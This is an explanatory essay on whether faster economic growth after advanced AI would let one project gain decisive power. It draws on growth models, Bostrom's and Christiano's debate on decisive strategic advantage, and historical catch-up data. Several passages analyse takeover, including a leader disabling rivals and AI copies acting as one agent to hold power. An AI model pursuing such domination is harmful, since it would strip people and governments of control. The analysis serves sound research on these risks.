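# Does faster economic growth after advanced AI make it more likely that one project gains decisive power?

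## The question and the terms it uses

Some economists and AI researchers expect the world economy to grow many times faster than it does now once machines can do most of the work people do. A short head start could then matter far more than it did in past technology races. An AI project (the organisation that builds and directs an AI system, whether a company, a state or an alliance) might develop such machines a few months before its rivals and then outgrow them so far that they sell their operations or become irrelevant. Whether faster growth makes that outcome more likely is an open question. People often misunderstand each other when they debate it, partly because they mean different things by a "fast" change and by a "lead".

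Suppose two rivals are identical except that the follower reaches each level of output six months after the leader. In an economy that doubles every 25 years, six months of growth comes to about 1.4%, so the follower produces 98.6 units when the leader produces 100. If the economy instead doubles every month, output grows 64-fold in six months, and the same six-month delay means the follower produces fewer than two units when the leader produces 100.

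### Growth rates and leads

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a given period, normally a year. The doubling time gives the same information but is easier to picture when growth is fast. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, which is roughly the slow case in the example, output doubles in about 23 years.

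Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes as long as the one before. It is superexponential when the rate itself keeps rising, so that the doublings come closer together. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might transform the economy, illustrates this with a made-up series in which one doubling takes 24 years, the next 8, then 2, then 1. World output has grown in both ways. In the data Davidson uses, its doubling time fell from 223 years in the period up to 1820 to 33 years in the period up to 1913. Since 1940 it has varied between 15 and 31 years without a clear trend.

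If growth speeds up and then settles at a new steady rate, the final speedup factor is the new rate divided by the old one. Going from a doubling every 25 years to a doubling every month is a factor of 300, because 25 years contain 300 months. The comparison must use doubling times or, equivalently, continuously compounded rates. Annual percentage rates would inflate the factor to some 146,000, because monthly doubling compounds to about 410,000% growth a year, compared with today's 2.8%. For scale, the economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, estimated that growth sped up about 250-fold in the move from foraging to farming and about 60-fold in the move from farming to industry.

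The example held the time lead fixed and let the size lead change. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which was six months in both cases. The size lead is the ratio of the leader's output or capability to the follower's at one moment, which was 1.014 in the slow economy and 64 in the fast one. A constant time lead produces a constant size lead under exponential growth, but a growing one under superexponential growth, because percentage growth is higher each month than the month before.

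The time lead can shrink, though, because technology spreads from leader to follower through sales, imitation, leaks, spying and the movement of staff. Economists call this process diffusion.

### What would count as decisive

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Being 64 times larger than one competitor is not enough by itself, since the rest of the world still has its own armies, laws and factories.

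A singleton might emerge after one project gains decisive power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

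Having a decisive strategic advantage and forming a singleton are therefore separate events. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asks separately whether a project will get the advantage and whether it will then use it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. Sytsma's term, decisive economic advantage, means a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Such a lead can begin with a modest head start, and the leader need not want to rule anyone.

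### The transition and the growth after it

The speed of the transition to advanced AI is distinct from the growth rate that follows it, but much of the debate conflates the two. Writers on AI usually call the transition the takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure it as the time from the first AI of roughly human level to either AI that far exceeds people in almost everything or a world in which AI does almost all productive work. They expect a slow takeoff to result in several powers, because the first developers would probably license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up with their own alternatives.

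Davidson further divides the takeoff into the growth of AI's abilities and the growth of its effects on the world. Abilities could grow faster than effects, since regulators might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. To measure the effects, Davidson uses a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

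These measures describe the approach, not how fast the economy would be growing years later. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a research note about AI progress rather than the whole economy, distinguishes the suddenness of the change and the initial speed-up from any later acceleration, the peak growth rate and the level at which progress stops. According to the note, the handover from human to AI researchers could take anything from months to decades, and over that period progress could become twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

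Hanson also gives separate numbers for the two speeds. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, which extrapolates from past eras of growth, the transition takes about five years, and by the end the economy is doubling every month or faster. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson argues that very rapid growth requires only machines that match people at most important mental tasks, however gradually those machines arrive.

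The speed of automation can differ greatly from the speed of growth afterwards. In one hypothetical world, work takes thirty years to automate, and the economy then doubles every month. Competitors have decades to keep pace, but any that finishes six months behind the leader will be 64 times smaller for as long as the delay lasts. In another, everything is automated in a week, and the economy then grows at 6% a year. The first project may well be the only one to finish, but growth afterwards does little to widen its lead, because a six-month delay makes a competitor only about 3% smaller. Arguments about fast takeoff apply to the second world, while the effect of fast growth after advanced AI is clearest in the first.

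### Who would hold the advantage

"One project wins" can mean that the winner is a country, a company, the handful of people who direct the project, or a single AI system. Sytsma's model, for instance, has a leading bloc and a following bloc, which can also stand for individual countries. A result about blocs does not carry over to a firm inside one of them, because the firm's government can tax it, regulate it or take it over.

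The atomic bomb illustrates the difference. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, most of them building or operating plants. Scientists designed the weapon, and the army and the elected government controlled it. A member of the reading group suggested that the United States could have used its early monopoly on the bomb to dominate the world. KatjaGrace found this plausible but pointed out that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same.

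AI adds a complication that the bomb did not have. KatjaGrace notes that copies of one system could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give no one a strategic advantage, if different owners use them for different ends. A company that sold adapted versions of its AI to thousands of customers would spread the technology everywhere without ruling anything. For the AI itself to hold power, its copies would have to act as one agent, which is a further assumption.

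### Bostrom's argument and Christiano's reply

Bostrom begins his case for a single winner by comparing how long the takeoff lasts with how far the first project leads the second. In six races between the great powers over technologies such as the fission bomb and satellite launchers, the nearest follower trailed by between one month and five years. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be shorter than almost any such gap, so the first project would finish before the second began. If the takeoff lasted decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. For a takeoff of months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

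The leader can still gain a decisive advantage when the two projects overlap. Suppose it takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader spends the first nine months reaching what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. It covers the enormous remaining distance in the last three months. When it finishes, the rival is six months in and still three months short of its own crossover. The time lead is still six months, but the size lead has grown enormously because growth is superexponential and the leader reached the steep part first. Bostrom judged that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to make it permanent by disabling the competition.

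Bostrom accepted that imitation holds leaders back. But a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use what it copies, and an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire away.

The scenario depends heavily on how progress is spread over the year. If the same year of progress ran at an even pace, the rival would be halfway there when the leader finished. Another difficulty, which KatjaGrace raised in the reading group's discussion, is that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar speed. Even in Bostrom's version, the leader has to use a few months of superiority to take control of the planet, and other people may have noticed what is going on.

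Christiano answered in a guest contribution to the same reading group that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition, rather than letting a small group take over. A small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its smaller size. It also has a strong reason to sell or lease the technology, which earns more when more people use it. So anyone who expects AI to produce a single winner has to explain what makes AI unusual.

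The explanation Christiano found in Bostrom was an abrupt jump in productivity, and Christiano put a number on it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. In the comments he added that even 10,000-fold would leave the team with only a modest share of world output. (A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, when the world economy produced roughly $80 trillion a year.)

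One commenter objected that a project doesn't need half the world economy if it can overpower the armies or steal from others. Christiano replied that governments seem more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to get away with plundering everyone else. He conceded to Bostrom that very fast changes in capability, especially surprising ones, would lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

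The billion-dollar team now looks small. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and took in $16.3 billion of revenue (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). That spending, about $18 billion a year, would have to grow about 560-fold to reach Christiano's $10 trillion, and somewhat more to match the share of the world economy that $10 trillion represented in 2014, because the economy has grown since then.

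Fast growth changes the calculation more than the budget does. A 10,000-fold gain is a little over 13 doublings. With a doubling every 25 years, a project would have to be more than 330 years ahead of the world to be 10,000 times as productive. The lead it needs falls to about 13 months with a doubling every month, or about nine months for the 560-fold gain. Neither of these shorter leads requires a sudden jump. This weakens the part of Christiano's reply that rests on how large the gain must be. His point about diffusion still stands, because the lead gives the project that advantage only if it can keep its technology to itself for all those months, and everyone else has strong reasons to buy or copy it.

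## How fast the economy could grow after AI, and where growth would settle

Estimates of economic growth after AI range from barely above the present rate to fast enough to double the economy in under two weeks. They differ mostly because of their assumptions about whether machines take over all human work or only most of it, and whether technology keeps improving afterward.

### Why automating labour could raise growth

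An economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A second excavator, for example, adds little for a firm with only one driver. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, rich countries have kept growing mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year. If machines could also do the driver's work, the economy could use its output to build both excavators and the machines that drive them, and these would produce more output to invest in the next ones.

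Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, quantify this loop. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work a person can.) Once no task in their model needs a person, $100 of machinery produces $50 of goods a year. The model's savers are patient enough to reinvest 56% of that, or $28. Replacing worn-out machinery takes $10, which leaves $18 for new machinery, so the stock grows by 18%. The next year, $118 of machinery produces $59, savers reinvest the same share, and the stock again grows by 18%.

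Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of it produces in a year. Growth equals sA − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Here that is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18% a year. The rate is constant because s, A and δ don't change. The economy settles at 18% whether automation takes five years or twenty, but it gets there later if automation is slower.

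The growth rate keeps rising if A, the amount a machine produces, keeps rising. If better designs doubled A, growth would rise to 46% at the same saving rate. If technology improves at a steady pace, the growth rate grows exponentially.

Machines that can do research add another feedback loop, because extra output can then also speed up technical progress. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances. An estimate by Bloom and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek use, implies that technology grows only about a third as fast as research effort. If that is right, automating research alone wouldn't cause runaway growth. A 10% improvement in technology would yield 10% more output to spend on automated researchers, but they would improve technology by only about another 3%, which would in turn add about 1%, with each further gain smaller than the last.

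Automating production as well makes the loop much stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth accelerates if doubling every machine, including automated workers, raises output by more than about 60%. (Formally, output rises with K^β, where K is the stock of machines, and β must exceed 0.68, which is 1 minus the Bloom figure of 0.32.) A second copy of every factory and every worker should come close to doubling output, so the condition is not hard to meet. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with data in place of research: accumulating either data or capital alone gives finite growth, but accumulating both makes growth rise without limit.

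This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and in the models it reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the models describe the acceleration only until some outside limit slows it.

Land, minerals and other inputs that nobody can manufacture are one such limit. Trammell and Korinek suppose that these inputs earn 5% of income. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus the share of income earned by inputs that can accumulate. Today that share is about a third, so technical progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. After automation the share is 95%, and the same technical progress gives steady growth of 20% a year. But if machines also do the research, the economy still passes Erdil and Besiroglu's test, and growth accelerates despite the fixed supply of land and minerals.

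Long-run history gives some support to the idea that growth could accelerate after AI. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. On the explanation it examines, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth soon stopped accelerating. On this account, AI workers would restore the loop. However, the figures for early centuries are rough, and the curve that fits them best implies infinite world output by 2047, which is impossible.

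### What the estimates come to

The highest growth estimates come from extrapolating history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides two million years of estimated world output into eras of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. If the next jump multiplies the growth rate by as much as one of the earlier jumps did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler fit to the same data gives a doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years.

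Hanson prefers the fit that gives weeks, but it relies on a 6.3-year doubling time that no one has observed. In that fit, the world economy is still moving slowly towards that pace, and industry's contribution overtakes everything older in about 2020. Growth of around 3% shows no sign of this acceleration. Starting from the actual doubling time of about 25 years, the same jumps give a next doubling time of five to nine weeks, and the 60-fold jump in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article gives five months. There have been too few transitions to estimate the size of the next one precisely.

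*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) gives a more modest estimate. It takes a standard growth model and lets computers replace workers once they become cheap enough. Growth then rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on people for some jobs, so that human labour still earns 5% of income, the economy doubles every 27 months. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that computer prices keep halving every two years. With constant prices, the same formula gives growth of only about 4% after automation. The paper also cites a projection, with wide uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

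Erdil and Besiroglu, like Davidson, ask how likely growth is to exceed 30% a year, which they call explosive. This threshold is not an estimate of where growth would settle. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that cheap AI workers could be enough to push growth past it without further technical progress. They estimate that the hardware for one such worker would cost about $15,000 if software became as efficient as the brain, and that an economy saving a fifth of its output would then grow by 30% a year. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

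More recently, Binder (2026) estimated how fast factories could physically copy themselves, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* and in more detail in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The estimates use the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In the calculation, robots and computers replace every worker, and all output goes into building more capacity. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, so the cost of replacing workers hardly slows growth. The main limit is the time that machines, buildings and power plants take to produce their own replacements.

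If labour were free and factories ran day and night as in a wartime mobilisation, output would grow at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computers lowers this to 0.79. Poorer ores and the shift away from fossil fuels lower it further to 0.70. Construction delays bring it to 0.59, at which output doubles every 1.2 years. If people consume part of the output, as standard models of saving predict, the rate falls to 0.32 and output doubles every 2.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar, also for full automation, as broadly consistent with a doubling time of about a year.

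These rates are for physical output, not GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to mean what it does now. They also describe an economy that has already shifted to heavy industry, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of 1%. That shift would take time, as Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Other methods of production would allow faster growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that producers remove the offices and driver's cabs that exist only for people, run every plant more like the best ones, and bring back older methods that used more labour and less equipment. The doubling time then falls to four to eight months. In the fourth part, solar panels that need to last only one year instead of 25 could let the energy supply double in 9 to 23 days.

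The table shows these figures as final speedup factors, relative to a baseline economy that doubles every 25 years. Every factor would be about 40% larger if the baseline were growth of 2% a year, a common forecast for the United States.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Doubling time | Final speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation, fixed technology | 3.9 years | 6.5 |
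| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | Threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year | 2.6 years | 9.5 |
| Hanson, 2001 model | Computer prices halve every two years | 18 months | 17 |
| Binder, part 1 | Present methods, some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 11 to 21 |
| Binder, part 1 | Present methods, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | 21 to 34 |
| Binder, part 3 | Best present and past methods | 4 to 8 months | 38 to 75 |
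| Binder, part 4 | Short-lived solar panels, energy limit only | 9 to 23 days | 400 to 1,000 |
| Hanson, simpler historical fit | Next jump matches an earlier one | 0.05 to 4 years | 6 to 500 |
| Hanson, preferred historical fit | Next jump matches an earlier one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 570 to 1,000 |

The factors up to 75 are based on standard growth models or on production methods that people have used, but the larger ones are much less well supported. The solar figure covers a single sector, and Binder leaves open whether robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could keep up. A commenter on part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that cutting-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck even for a doubling every year.

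### What would end the acceleration

New equipment takes time to build, ship and start up, and this delay eventually matters more to growth than how productive the equipment is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a toy economy that makes one good and reinvests all of it. If machines produce *a* times their own value each year and new ones enter service after *T* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*). When *a* = 1 and *T* = 1, output doubles about every 15 months. Machines ten times as productive shorten the doubling time only to about five months, and machines a hundred times as productive to about eleven weeks.

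Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to three to six months. For the economy to double every few weeks, delays throughout the supply chain would have to shrink to days.

Research also has delays, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. In the extreme case that Trammell and Korinek describe, technical progress has a maximum speed however many researchers work on it. Automated researchers would reach that speed sooner but wouldn't exceed it. This limit alone wouldn't stop the economy from accelerating, since fully automated factories that improve at a constant rate still copy themselves faster each year. Growth would settle if scarce resources also limited it, as in the example with a steady 20%. AI might also raise the maximum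 speed of progress, since large systems could combine more ideas at once than a human brain can.

Weak incentives could also limit research. A company that improves a process profits only until someone else finds a better one. If improvements arrive ever faster, that period shrinks towards zero, and so does the incentive to invest in research.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes full automation and still rules out runaway growth. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, output grows exactly as fast as computing power. If AI does the science too, technology also improves faster, but the growth of computing power sets the pace of that improvement. Growth could still be fast, because the paper takes the growth of computing power as given. The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, according to Trammell and Korinek. At that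 pace, output would grow 30 times faster than now, even without automated science. That pace probably couldn't last, because computing has expanded from a small base (information-processing equipment is still under 2% of US GDP) and no sector can indefinitely outgrow the economy that supplies it.

Energy would limit growth early on. If it used present-day solar panels instead of fossil fuels, the automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* could double no faster than every 17 months (a growth rate of 0.48 a year). Fossil fuels would allow more than twice that rate, but the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Burning coal on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

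The light panels would remove that limit, but not the one set by sunlight. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would use all of it after a little over 12 doublings. That would take about 300 years at today's pace, but only about a year if output doubled every month. An economy therefore could not grow that fast for long unless it used far less energy per unit of output or found other energy sources.

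Materials are less of an obstacle at first. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. If the new panels provided the world's power, known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of supply, but seawater contains iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible.

Governments could forbid the whole process, but Erdil and Besiroglu think that would generally take lasting cooperation between countries. Binder adds that any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years than those that didn't. Slowing growth takes much less cooperation than stopping it. The fastest schedules in *The AI Industrial Explosion* allow no time for permits or paperwork, so any delay from these would add directly to the generation time.

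### Whether growth will accelerate at all

Many economists expect AI to speed up growth little or not at all, and the past two centuries support this view. Machines took over much of spinning, harvesting and calculating, yet growth in the leading economies stayed roughly constant. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, explains why this is a problem for the simplest model of automation. In that model, growth and capital's share of income both rise as machines take over tasks, but neither has risen in the long-run data.

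Growth may have stayed steady through decades of automation because tasks depend on one another. When machines take over half of the remaining work, people concentrate on the other half, and output is limited by how much of it they can do. Trammell and Korinek show that if automation removes a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate. Partial automation should therefore produce steady growth, so the steady growth of past decades is weak evidence about how an economy with no human tasks left would grow.

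Economists who stress "weak links" doubt that the last tasks will be automated quickly. If people must still carry out one essential step in making goods or doing research, cheaper machines everywhere else add less and less to output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes this argument to Jones, writing alone and with Tonetti, and contrasts it with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

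Forecasts for the next few years are lower still. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect to 1.25% of extra output over a decade, or 0.12% a year. Binder objects that the best-known forecast of this kind in effect assumes AI won't improve on its 2023 abilities for ten years.

That objection doesn't apply to the latest large survey, which asked what would happen if AI became very capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). The median respondent in every group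 expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, and the median AI expert expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Even at 5.3% growth, the economy would take 13 years to double, a speedup factor of 1.9. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become.

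These answers are stronger evidence than those from earlier surveys. In one that Davidson reviewed, experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, but nobody had prompted them to think about advanced AI. Even with advanced AI in mind, most of the new respondents expected growth far below 30%.

The rapid scenario does not reach full automation, however, so an economist could accept both the 3.5% in the survey and the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model. Growth between these two cases depends on how much work people keep. If they kept one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. That is a little over four doublings, which would take about nine years at the rate that allows for consumption. Binder expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then.

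Korinek and Suh simulate a case in which machines rapidly take over a large fraction of tasks, but some tasks are never automated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse at first because there are too many workers for the machinery available. By about the ninth year, the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to rise. Such an economy could grow very fast for a while without settling at a permanently higher rate, and the fast growth might still last long enough to matter for a race between AI projects.

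## How the same delay produces a bigger gap when growth is faster

A follower that moves along the leader's path D years late lacks exactly the growth that the leader had in the last D years. If the leader grew at a steady rate g during that time, then

size lead = e^(gD)

where e is about 2.718 and g is the continuously compounded growth rate. With growth of 3% a year and a delay of six months, gD is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. Since e^0.015 is 1.015, the leader is 1.5% ahead.

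Suppose AI then multiplies the old growth rate, g₀, by the final speedup factor, s. The size lead becomes e^(s × g₀ × D), which is the old size lead raised to the power s. When s is small, the gap grows roughly in proportion to it, so growth that is ten times as fast puts the leader 16% ahead instead of 1.5%. When s is large, the gap grows much faster than s. The leader is 4.5 times as large as the follower at s = 100, and 64 times as large if output doubles every month (s = 277).

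The table gives the size lead for three delays, starting from growth of 3% a year.

| Delay | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 30 | s = 100 | s = 277 (monthly doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.003 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.015 | 1.16 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 403 | 17 million |

A delay of one doubling time leaves the leader twice as large, and a delay of six leaves it 64 times as large, whether the doublings take years or weeks. The 17 million figure is hypothetical, because reaching it would take 24 doublings, about twice as many as the supply of sunlight would allow at today's energy efficiency.

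A delay of a few months matters much less at the better-supported growth rates. Binder's estimates for present production methods give doubling times between nine months and 2.2 years, so a six-month delay would make the leader 17% to 59% larger than its rival. The leader would need a head start of two and a half to seven years to be ten times as large.

The formula also assumes that the follower speeds up later than the leader. Without that delay, faster growth doesn't widen the gap. Suppose the follower is 1.5% smaller, and both economies jump to 30% growth on the same day because the inventor sells the technology to everyone at once. The follower stays 1.5% smaller, but the time it needs to reach the leader's current size falls from six months to 18 days.

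### When the gap opens, holds and closes

Two cars drive along the same road, the second always two seconds behind the first. In a village, at 36 km/h, they are 20 metres apart. When the first car leaves the village and speeds up to 108 km/h, it pulls away, and once both are on the open road they are 60 metres apart. The gap stays the same until the first car slows down for the next village, and it is back to 20 metres once both have slowed.

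Economies separated by a fixed delay behave the same way. If the leader's growth jumps from 3% to 30% in January and the follower's in July, the gap between them widens from 1.5% to 16% over those six months, then stays at 16% while both grow at 30%. If the leader reaches a physical limit and stops growing, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the gap disappears.

Very fast growth would produce a large gap that might not last long. With monthly doubling, the leader would run short of sunlight after about a year. A follower six months behind would then begin to catch up, so the leader would hold its full lead for only about six months. The gap closes completely only if each side faces a limit of its own, such as the best technology that physics allows. If both need the same land, ore or sunlight, the leader may have taken most of them before the follower can use them.

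### A model of countries that automate late

The most detailed use of this arithmetic is about countries rather than companies. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note on the website of the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates what would happen to poor countries if they automated ten years later than the frontier economies, which include China.

In this model, production consists of many tasks, and firms automate each one as soon as a machine is cheaper than a worker. The cost of machines falls steadily. Automation starts slowly, speeds up as machines become cheap enough for the many tasks of medium difficulty, and slows again when only the hardest are left, so the automated share follows an S-shaped curve. Firms in a poor country automate every task later because wages are lower and machines cost more to finance, power and maintain. If the ratio of machine costs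 to labour costs is ten times higher there, machine costs must halve another 3.3 times before firms automate the same task, which takes ten years if costs halve every three years.

Automation of the frontier economies takes 15 years, which allows a few years for software and research and about another decade for factories, power and regulation. Over that time, their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. Much of the acceleration comes late, and growth is still only 7.7% when machines have taken over half of the tasks people do now.

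Latham-Proença then compares two paths for the same group of poor countries, one with the AI boost at once and one with the boost ten years late. Ordinary growth is the same on both paths, so the final gap depends only on the extra 16 percentage points of annual growth from AI. Incomes end up e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95, times as high with immediate adoption, which means late adoption leaves them at about a fifth of what they would have been. The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would lose income worth $1.25 quadrillion in present value over 25 years.

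Most of the gap opens after the late adopters have started to automate. In the model's equations, the gap is about 1.4 to 1 in year 10, when they begin. It grows to 2.7 in year 15 and 4.4 in year 20, because the early adopters are still further along in automating, and it stops widening in year 25. A follower that judged the danger by the gap when it started would badly underestimate how large the gap would become.

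The final gap depends heavily on the length of the delay and how far automation goes. It is 2.2 to 1 with a five-year delay and about 25 to 1 with a 20-year delay. A ten-year delay produces a gap of 2.7 to 1 if machines take over only three-quarters of the remaining human tasks, and 1.8 to 1 if they take over half. The length of the transition affects only how soon the gap reaches its full size. However, faster falls in machine costs would shorten both the transition and the delay, so a very quick transition is unlikely to come with a very long delay.

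For AI companies, the important number in this calculation is the ten-year delay. Growth in the model is only nine times faster than before, so a rival delayed by six months would end up 8% behind. The model also leaves out trade, capital flows and political responses, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.

Latham-Proença describes four things that could happen to the gap after year 25. The gap stays at 4.95 if growth stays at 18%, and keeps widening if growth continues to accelerate. If the boost fades, the late adopters eventually receive all of it too, and the gap closes. The gap can also close while growth is still high, but only if the followers grow faster than the leaders. That would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, since machines have owners and take time to ship.

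Most economists' forecasts resemble the case in which the boost fades, because they describe a one-off gain. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, lists estimates that AI will raise GDP by a total of about 1% to 45%. These estimates assume that AI takes over only part of human work. If growth then returns to its earlier rate, a country that adopts late can fall behind by at most the total gain, even if the leader gets all of it before the follower starts.

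The model may overstate followers' prospects, since it assumes that they eventually complete the same curve. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many never have. Large parts of the world still lack full electrification and make little effective use of computers. Countries that did catch up usually began with low-wage manufacturing for export and reinvested the earnings, and AI could close that route by automating the low-wage work.

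Latham-Proença accepts that lasting differences in institutions, ownership or equipment could make the follower's boost smaller as well as later, but argues that this would strengthen the conclusion. If the leader settled at 18% growth and the follower at 12%, the ratio of their sizes would double about every 12 years indefinitely, and the formula with a fixed delay would no longer apply.

### The Industrial Revolution as a test

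The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of growth speeding up in one country first. Growth in Britain sped up gradually. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* estimates that British income per head grew by 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy rarely shrank.

Estimates in Maddison's *The World Economy, 1-2001 AD* (2003) allow a rough comparison of Britain with France. In 1820, French income per head was at a level Britain had passed in about 1660, a delay of some 160 years, and British income per head was 1.5 times as high. By 1870 the delay had fallen to about 42 years, but British income was 1.7 times French income, because Britain's growth had risen from about 0.25% a year to 1.25%. These figures fit the formula by construction, since the delay is measured from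 the British series itself. They still show that the income gap can widen while the delay shrinks, if growth rises proportionally more than the delay falls.

The early delay is uncertain. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures before 1870 contain a lot of guesswork.

The table shows Britain's share of world output and how many times higher its income per head was than that of three followers.

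| Year | British share of world output | Compared with France | Compared with China | Compared with Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 1.7 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 1.4 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 1.3 | 15.8 | 7.8 |
| 2001 | 3.2% | 0.95 | 5.6 | 13.5 |

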